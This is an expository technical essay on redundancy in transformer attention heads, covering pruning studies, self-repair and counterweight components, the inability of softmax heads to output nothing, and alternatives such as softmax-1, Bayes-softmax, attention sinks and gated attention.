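Two studies from 2019 made head redundancy widely known. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) removed heads from a trained English-to-French translation model without retraining it. It measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 96 heads, 16 in each of six layers. Removing a single head changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96, and for 4 of those 8 the score rose.

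Many layers could also work with only one of their heads. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reducing any single layer to its best head did not significantly reduce performance. An exception in the translation model was the last layer of encoder–decoder attention, which connects the translation to the original sentence. Reducing that layer to one head lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by more than 13 points.

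Removing heads from all layers together gave a less generous result. To choose the order, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a factor ξ, equal to 1 in the normal model, and calculated how sensitive the loss is to it:

importance of a head = average over inputs of |∂loss/∂ξ|

Without the absolute value, a head's helpful effects on some inputs would cancel its harmful effects on others. Starting with the least important heads, the team could remove about 20 per cent of the heads in the translation model and 40 per cent in BERT before performance noticeably declined, after which it fell sharply. Testing heads one at a time had therefore made far more of them seem dispensable than the model could lose together.

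In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed a much larger share of heads. Their English-to-Russian model had 48 encoder heads. They gave each head a gate, added a penalty for open gates to the training loss, and continued training. This closed 38 gates and lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, they could remove 44 heads with a drop of 0.25. The heads that stayed open longest mostly had recognizable functions, such as attending to a neighboring word or to a grammatically related one.

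The higher figure is partly due to continued training. As the number of heads shrank, the remaining heads took over some functions, and heads that had tracked neighboring words also began to track grammatical relations. The result shows how few heads an encoder needs after it has adapted, whereas Michel and colleagues tested how many the existing model could lose without further training.

### From removable to useless

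It is tempting to conclude that the removed heads were useless. That conclusion requires several premises:

1. Removing the head barely changes the model's score on a test.
2. The test covers the inputs on which the head could matter.
3. The head can still be removed at little cost when other heads are missing.
4. A small change in the score means that the head contributed little to the intact model.
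5. A head that the finished model can do without was also unnecessary during training.

An ordinary pruning experiment establishes only the first. The 2019 results count against the third, because heads that each model could lose individually could not all be removed together. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why pruning has such limits. In the relation-recognition task it studies, performance depends mainly on the total key dimension across all heads. Pruning reduces this total, so it should be safe only while enough capacity remains.

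Whether a test covers the relevant inputs depends on how different those inputs are. When Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on text from other sources, the effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5 and the most important heads tended to be the same, although the task had not changed. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* recounts an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of switching off a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub, a site for sharing code.

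Heads that seem redundant on one benchmark can still be needed for another task. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, used a collection of Wikipedia articles to identify redundant heads in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads. Switching off 729 of them improved perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on the Wikipedia text by 0.92. It also reduced the number of memorized training passages that the model reproduced word for word by 91.5 per cent, so the model had relied on at least some of these heads to recite passages.

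This does not mean that the 729 heads store the passages. Exact recitation is fragile because every token has to be right. If the probability of each correct token falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row falls from 61 to 8 per cent. Removing heads that have little to do with memory could therefore also have a large effect on recitation.

The causes of redundancy in current models are less well documented than the fact that these models can be pruned. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the redundancy to heads that put most of their attention weight on the first token, and gives an example from Gemma-3-4B. It also notes that pruning studies consistently find more redundancy in higher layers but usually explain this only after the fact.

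### Self-repair

The premise that a small change in score means a small contribution fails when the rest of the model compensates. Researchers call this self-repair. Components of a transformer add their outputs to a running sum, from which the model calculates its logits, so one can work out how much a head adds directly to the logit of the correct token. This amount is the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

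self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and judging the head by its removal would understate its contribution by more than half.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found large compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two effects together offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

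These experiments removed whole layers, while Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several model families, using general text. In Pythia-1B, they found that for many heads, especially in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal when results were averaged across a million tokens. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

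Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from other heads. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the running sum by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the sum, so the model divides by a smaller factor and the remaining contributions become slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head had a direct effect of 0.5, and the remaining contributions grow by 2 per cent. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 rather than 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure a rough indication.

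The way a head is removed therefore affects how redundant it appears. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with zeros caused this amplification on all the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text caused it on 91 per cent of them.

### Backups and counterweights

The best-known backup heads are in GPT-2 Small. They were studied on a task where a sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to continue with the other. Some heads copy the correct name to the output, and when researchers remove them, heads in later layers start to copy it instead. Rushing and Nanda found that these later heads also copy names in ordinary text with no heads removed, so they are backups on this task but in regular use on some other inputs.

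One possible explanation is that what later heads do depends on what earlier layers have left undone. A later head that can supply the name would do little if an early head had already supplied it, but would supply it if the early head were removed. Rushing and Nanda support this by showing that the later heads also copy names when given the input that the earlier ones normally receive. They also list evidence against it as a general account, because in their experience induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired in this way.

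Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation isn't a response to damage. In their view, some components always oppose a signal from an earlier component, and removing the signal removes the opposition. Ordinary removal cannot test this because it compares only two states, with and without the signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and set the main neurons carrying the verdict to different strengths λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it favors neither answer, and at −1 it favors the wrong one. They then measured each later component's contribution to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

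contribution = own part + γλ

If a component has an own part of 0.5 and γ = −1.5, it contributes −1 in the normal model and 0.5 when the signal is neutral. Removing the signal makes the component look like a backup that has switched on, although its contribution has followed the same line throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat until the signal became weak enough, and then rise.

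They tested 81 components, most of them single neurons or other small parts of a layer. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. They tested whole heads in the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads they could examine followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

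The evidence is strong for one true-or-false task, but the researchers chose components whose weights favor or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a different balance after removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL. Compensation restored 0.97 logits, 0.51 of them from remaining components that contributed more to the answer and the rest from weaker suppression and rescaling. This result is compatible with the straight-line rule, because a component that already supports the answer could also have a negative γ. Testing that would require weakening the retrieval heads in steps.

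The drop in performance from removing a head measures how well the rest of the model works without it, which can be very different from what the head does in the intact model.

### What spare heads do during training

To see when redundancy appears, Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German-to-English model after successive epochs, or passes over the training data. After the first two epochs, translation quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, as expected if the heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, the model could lose up to 40 per cent of its heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of its translation score. The heads therefore come to differ in importance during training.

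A head that is unimportant at the end of training could still have made learning faster. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence showed images of two handwritten characters with random labels, then another image of one of them, and the model had to give its label. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a while because the model was only choosing between the two labels in the sequence. It then rose to almost 100 per cent as several heads in the second layer became induction heads.

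Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads had almost no effect, except for Head 3, the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy to about 98 per cent. Keeping only Head 3 also gave about 98 per cent. The weaker heads could together replace Head 3, and because they are in the same layer, their outputs did not change when it was removed, which makes them closer to duplicates than to backups. Several of the other heads could also do much of the task alone, which was not apparent from removing one head at a time.

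The team then retrained the network from the same starting weights once for each of the eight second-layer heads, keeping only that head active in that layer throughout. Every version eventually learned the task almost perfectly, but the sudden improvement came later than with all eight heads. The extra heads therefore sped up learning here but weren't necessary for it.

A likely reason is that having more heads raises the chance that one starts close to a useful solution and reaches it first. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and also emerged first in the full network. Chance differences at the start do not explain the whole order, though, because Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest alone. The presence of Head 3 may have helped it. In the retrieval model, more heads instead slow the split, but that model averages the heads' outputs, whereas a standard transformer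 adds them.

Spare heads may also improve the final result in translation. Voita and colleagues compared pruned models with models that had the same arrangement of heads from the start of training. The table gives the models' BLEU scores for English to Russian, and its head counts include both the encoder and the decoder.

| Heads | Pruned from the full model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
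| 144 (full model) | | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The pruned models did better at every size, by up to half a point. Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with few heads. The comparison is somewhat confounded because the pruned models started from a fully trained network and then trained further. The result does not conflict with the induction experiment, in which a single second-layer head was enough for the whole task.

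It is less clear whether training favors backups for their own sake. Dropout would favor them because it disables parts of the network at random, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They conjecture that gradient descent might occasionally damage a component, creating a "natural dropout". *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair of one name-copying head grew steadily while a model trained further on the name task. Better backups could explain this, but compensation measured in logits can also grow because the head itself contributes more.

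Heads can also compensate for one another through changes in their weights. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, found that some heads' induction scores in Pythia-160M fell sharply while others rose. In the smaller Pythia-14M, the scores differed by at most about 0.1 and mostly moved in the same direction.

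## Why softmax heads cannot switch off

Pruning removes a head for every input, even if the head helps on some inputs and does harm on others. Such a head should contribute when it finds a relevant token and return nothing when it doesn't. In the retrieval task, a softmax head can't return nothing, because its weights always sum to one. It returns a weighted average of tokens even if none of them are relevant.

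### What a head returns when it finds nothing

The average of tokens that a head doesn't recognize is noise with respect to the answer, but the head still adds it to the layer's output. At D = 10,000, the average of four such tokens has a length of about 50, half that of a single token.

Suppose two heads have aligned with a mean-zero feature in opposite directions. In a sequence of five tokens, the relevant token scores 6 with head 1 and −6 with head 2, and the four irrelevant tokens score 0 with both.

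| | Weight on relevant token | Weight on each irrelevant token |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| Head 2 | 0.001 | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.495 | 0.126 |
| Correct | 1 | 0 |

The loss is 0.505² + 4 × 0.126² = 0.32. If the feature changes sign, the heads swap roles and the loss stays the same. Larger scores reduce the loss only to about 0.31, because the averaged weights then approach 0.5 and 0.125. In real sequences the irrelevant tokens have unequal scores, so head 2 gives the most weight to whichever one scores highest by chance. If it gave that token all its weight, the loss would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

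### Why fixed weights for the heads are not enough

A layer could also give its heads unequal weights. Sagitova and colleagues study this option as softmax-v, in which each head has a trainable weight, the same for every sequence, that imitates the scaling effect of a value matrix. They claim that neither softmax nor softmax-v can bring the error close to zero, however strong the signal, if a signal θ and its opposite −θ both occur with non-negligible probability.

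For heads with equal weights, a short argument gives an explicit limit. Changing θ to −θ reverses the signal's contribution to a head's score and leaves the noise alone. For one of the two signs, the signal therefore fails to raise the relevant token's score. The noise treats all tokens alike, so in that case the head gives the relevant token a weight of at most 1/L on average. For the other sign the weight is at most 1. If both signs are equally likely, then

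average weight on the relevant token ≤ (1 + 1/L) / 2

For five tokens the limit is 0.6. The remaining 0.4 falls on the four irrelevant tokens, so the loss is at least 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.20. Variation around these averages can only increase the squared error. The limit holds for any number of heads and any signal strength.

Fixed nonnegative weights can improve on this only a little. The best choice has weights that sum to 1.5, which allows at most 0.9 on the relevant token and leaves 0.15 on each irrelevant one, so the loss is at least 0.10.

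The published proof also covers negative weights, but it wrongly assumes that all heads respond more strongly to the same one of the two signs, which is false for opposed heads. With negative weights, the claim itself fails for strong signals. One counterexample uses the two heads from the example, each with a weight of 4/3, and a third head with a weight of −5/3 that attends equally to all five tokens. The relevant token receives 4/3 × 0.991 − 1/3 = 0.988 and each irrelevant token about 0.003, so the loss is only 0.0002. The third head subtracts the noise that the mismatched head adds. This works only if the irrelevant tokens have nearly equal scores, which requires a signal much stronger than the noise.

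### Softmax-1

A small change to the softmax lets a head reduce its own output. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, used a version called softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator. Evan Miller had proposed the same formula in 2023. Sagitova and colleagues replace the 1 with a trainable term for each head and multiply all heads by a shared scale v:

aⱼ = v × exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_L))

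The bias b acts as a threshold. If the exponentials of the scores add up to much more than exp(b), the head behaves like an ordinary softmax head, but if they add up to much less, its attention weights shrink toward zero.

In the example, the exponentials add up to 407 for head 1 and 4 for head 2. A bias of 3 puts the threshold between these sums, at exp(3) ≈ 20, so head 1 keeps 95 per cent of its weight and head 2 keeps 17 per cent. A scale of 2 makes up for one head dropping out of the average, and the loss falls from 0.32 to 0.011.

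For very strong signals, the error of softmax-1 can approach zero. Sagitova and colleagues prove this by letting the signal's length B, which measures its strength, grow together with the heads' alignments. The relevant token then scores about B² with the matching head, while irrelevant tokens have scores of order B, so a bias of B^1.5 falls between them. With B = 9, for example, the relevant token scores about 81, the bias is 27, and irrelevant tokens have scores of around 9.

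The shared scale v remains a weakness because it is correct for only one number of active heads, and each head compares its scores with its own threshold regardless of how many others are active. Suppose a layer has four heads and v = 2, so each head that recognizes the relevant token adds 0.5 to that token's weight. If exactly two heads recognize the token, its weight is 1, which is correct. If only one does, the weight is 0.5, and if three do, it is 1.5. The loss is about 0.25 in both cases.

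### Bayes-softmax

To find the lowest possible error, Sagitova and colleagues calculated the best predictor for someone who knows the hidden features and how often each signal occurs. This predictor weights each token by the probability that it is the relevant one, given the whole sequence. Its squared error is called the Bayes risk.

For a particular signal θ, let k(θ) = θ₁k\*₁ + … + θ_F k\*_F be the vector that the data add to the relevant token. The noise is normal with variance 1, so a token x has a probability density proportional to exp(−|x − k(θ)|²/2) if it is relevant and exp(−|x|²/2) if it is not. The ratio of the two is

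exp(k(θ) · x − |θ|²/2)

because the squared length of k(θ) is close to |θ|² for large D. Every position is equally likely in advance. Weighting each possible signal by its probability P(θ) therefore gives

probability that token j is relevant ∝ sum over θ of P(θ) × exp(k(θ) · xⱼ − |θ|²/2)

If θ has H possible values, H heads can compute this sum. Each head's vector is k(θ) for one value, and its bias is

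b = log P(θ) − |θ|²/2

The bias favors common signals. It also corrects for length, because a longer vector produces larger exponentials even on pure noise. The weight of token j in the layer's output is then

Aⱼ = sum over heads of exp(w_h · xⱼ + b_h) / sum over heads and tokens of exp(w_h · xᵢ + b_h)

Bayes-softmax uses a single denominator for all heads, so each head's share of the output depends on how strongly it responds compared with the others.

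The paper gives the bias as −|θ|² × log P(θ)/2, which does not follow from its formula for the best predictor. If a single feature has weight 2 with probability 0.8 and weight −4 with probability 0.2, the correct biases are −2.2 and −9.6. The printed expression instead gives 0.4 and 12.9, which strongly favors the rarer signal. The mistake doesn't affect the simulations, because training sets the biases there.

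In the two-head example, the biases are equal and cancel out. Head 1 supplies 99 per cent of the layer's total weight, and nobody has to choose a threshold.

| Method | Weight on relevant token | Weight on each irrelevant token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, averaged | 0.495 | 0.126 | 0.32 |
| Softmax-1 (b = 3, v = 2) | 0.944 | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Bayes-softmax | 0.981 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The choice between softmax, softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax also affects how fast heads specialize. According to the coefficients Sagitova and colleagues give for the saddle at zero alignment, Bayes-softmax heads split along a feature of strength ν at the rate 2(L − 1)ν/(HL²). For softmax heads, this rate is multiplied by 1 − 2/L, so with five tokens they split at 60 per cent of the Bayes-softmax speed. Softmax-1 heads split at a speed between the two. With only two tokens, splitting helps Bayes-softmax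 heads but not softmax heads.

### Errors after training

Sagitova and colleagues trained layers with each method on sequences of five tokens and repeated every setting five times. They first varied the number of heads, with four features and a signal strength of 10. When the signal had a fixed list of possible values, Bayes-softmax reached the Bayes risk once there were at least as many heads as values. Gradient descent can therefore find the best predictor in these cases.

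A Gaussian signal has infinitely many possible values, so its error kept falling as the number of heads grew. With four features, five heads already came close to the optimum, probably because five is the smallest number of vectors in four dimensions for which every nonzero signal has a positive dot product with at least one of them.

They then fixed two features and four heads and varied the signal strength. With an equally strong Gaussian signal in both features, the gap between softmax and softmax-1 widened as the signal grew, and softmax's error levelled off. Making the head weights trainable did not close the gap, so if training used negative weights to cancel the noise, this worked less well than switching heads off.

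With the flipping signal, softmax and softmax-1 performed about equally well at all strengths. This fits the theory, because the constant feature never changes sign and so the exact opposite of a signal never occurs. If both features have strength 4, the signal is (2, 2) or (2, −2). A head with alignments (2, 1) gives the relevant token an average score of 6 in the first case and 2 in the second. Its partner, with alignments (2, −1), gives it 2 and 6, so both heads can attend to the token in either case.

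The ranking also held for the handwritten digits hidden in noise, where softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax both had lower final errors than softmax. The Bayes-softmax heads showed clearly distinct digit patterns instead of the blends that softmax heads learn. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because no digit image is the exact opposite of another, so the advantage of switching heads off does not depend on perfectly symmetric data.

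### How a head can be removable and still add noise

Sagitova and colleagues also pruned trained layers with eight heads and four features. They removed heads one at a time in a greedy order and rescaled the output after each removal to keep its overall size constant. They could remove about four of the eight heads without a serious loss of performance. In general, the number of removable heads was close to H − F, which leaves about one head per feature.

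This is consistent with the claim that surplus heads add noise if we distinguish duplicate heads from opposed ones. Without that distinction, the claim seems to imply that removing surplus heads should improve performance. Suppose a layer has four softmax heads. Two score the relevant token at 6 when the feature is positive, and the other two do so when it is negative. The table shows the loss for different sets of remaining heads, again with five tokens and scores of 0 for the irrelevant ones.

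| Heads kept | Feature positive | Feature negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of each kind | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| One of each kind | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Two positive, one negative | 0.144 | 0.560 | 0.352 |
| Positive heads only | 0.0001 | 1.248 | 0.624 |

Removing one duplicate from each pair changes nothing, so two of the four heads are redundant. Pruning cannot remove the noise, however, because the noise comes from the heads whose sign is opposite to the feature's, and the feature's sign varies between sequences. Removing all the negative heads almost eliminates the error when the feature is positive but makes it four times as large when the feature is negative.

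The two-head example also helps explain why pruning beyond the safe number of heads made softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax deteriorate more than softmax, with errors that varied more between runs. In the example, removing one head raises the error from 0.32 to 0.62 for softmax and from 0.0005 to 0.62 for Bayes-softmax. The Bayes-softmax heads do more distinct work, so losing one that the layer needs increases the error more.

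### Attention sinks in language models

As a partial substitute for switching off, many heads in language models give most of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the rule that softmax weights sum to one. The first token is a convenient place for unneeded weight because every later position can attend to it.

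Xiao and colleagues found the sinks while trying to save memory on long texts. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. If a sink normally receives 0.9 of a head's attention weight, deleting it multiplies all the other weights by ten, and the head adds far more of the other tokens' content to the layer's output than it normally would.

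A sink can silence a head only if the sink's value vector is close to zero. A token with a score of 3 and a value of zero has the same effect as a softmax-1 bias of 3, because it enlarges the denominator and adds nothing to the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) tested whether training finds this solution. The task required a single head to produce an output for some inputs and none for others. In every run, the head learned a sink with a value near zero instead of spreading its attention over tokens whose values cancel.

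Induction heads in trained language models behave similarly. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, these heads attend almost entirely to the start of the text when nothing repeats. In the second copy of a repeated random sequence, 84 to 93 per cent of the attention went to the tokens that induction would select. Someone who tested only on ordinary text could therefore mistake an induction head for an inactive one.

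### Softmax-1 and gates in language models

If sinks exist because heads need a way to contribute nothing, they should disappear when the attention function provides one. Kaul and colleagues tested this by training two versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. With ordinary softmax, the first token received the largest weight in 53 per cent of head-position pairs. With softmax-1, which lets heads contribute nothing, the figure was 2 per cent. In a further test, they let tokens among the first ten attend to later ones in that group. A sink still formed, but on the fifth token. Softmax thus explains why a sink forms, and the order in which tokens become visible helps determine where.

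Replacing softmax with softmax-1 barely changed perplexity, which went from 22.9 to 22.7. A language model that already has sinks gains little from a second way to switch off its heads. In the retrieval task, the same replacement greatly reduces the error, probably because no token there can serve as a sink.

Xiao and colleagues had less success with softmax-1 in a model with 160 million parameters. The model still depended on the first four tokens of a long text. Its perplexity was 18.0 when it kept them and 29,214 when it kept none of them. Adding a trainable sink token to the start of every training text worked better, and the model then needed only that token. The two studies measured different things and trained their models differently, so it remains unclear how completely softmax-1 replaces sinks.

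A gate controls a head's output more directly. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the current token. They compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
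|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One for each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Fixed, the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Unable to fall below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The fixed gates are the closest counterpart to softmax-v, and they left most of the sink in place. So did gates that could not close and gates that all heads shared. Sinks nearly vanished only when each head had its own gate that could close in response to the input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also found that gates that depended on the current state of the text eliminated sinks, while gates that were fixed or depended only on a token's position or identity did not.

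Switching heads off explains only part of the improvement in perplexity. Gates that could not fall below one half still achieved nearly half of the best gate's gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute this gain to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between the value and output matrices, which otherwise act as a single linear map. They also tried increasing the number of query heads from 32 to 48, which added as many parameters as the best gate but lowered perplexity only to 5.953, so gating the existing heads helped more than adding new ones.

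Sinks can persist even in models with a built-in alternative. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 has a trainable sink in its softmax, yet its first token can still receive substantial attention. Punctuation marks can also act as local sinks, so measuring attention to one token may miss some silent heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that the evidence for gating comes from models with at most 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, whereas current models use different designs and text lengths.

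### Whether the rest of the network can remove the noise

The noise from mismatched heads may matter less in a real transformer, because value matrices, output matrices or feed-forward layers could remove some of it. Sagitova and colleagues accept this but reply that value and output transformations are the same for every input, so they cannot fully suppress a head that is useful for some sequences but not others. They also point out that softmax-1 and attention sinks make a difference in real transformers.

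The reply is too strong for value matrices. A value matrix is fixed, but its output depends on which token the head attends to. If the matrix maps the first token to almost zero, the head can output almost nothing by attending mostly to that token when it finds no relevant one. Real softmax heads can therefore switch off if a suitable token is available. Heads in the retrieval task cannot, because the irrelevant tokens are all noisy and none is marked as a default to attend to.

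The reply also does not cover feed-forward layers, whose response to a head's output can change with the input. The evidence on them is indirect. The language models in these experiments have feed-forward layers and still develop sinks, and Qiu and colleagues' models still improved when their heads were given gates that could close. Removing noise in later layers therefore does not seem to fully substitute for keeping it out of the attention output.
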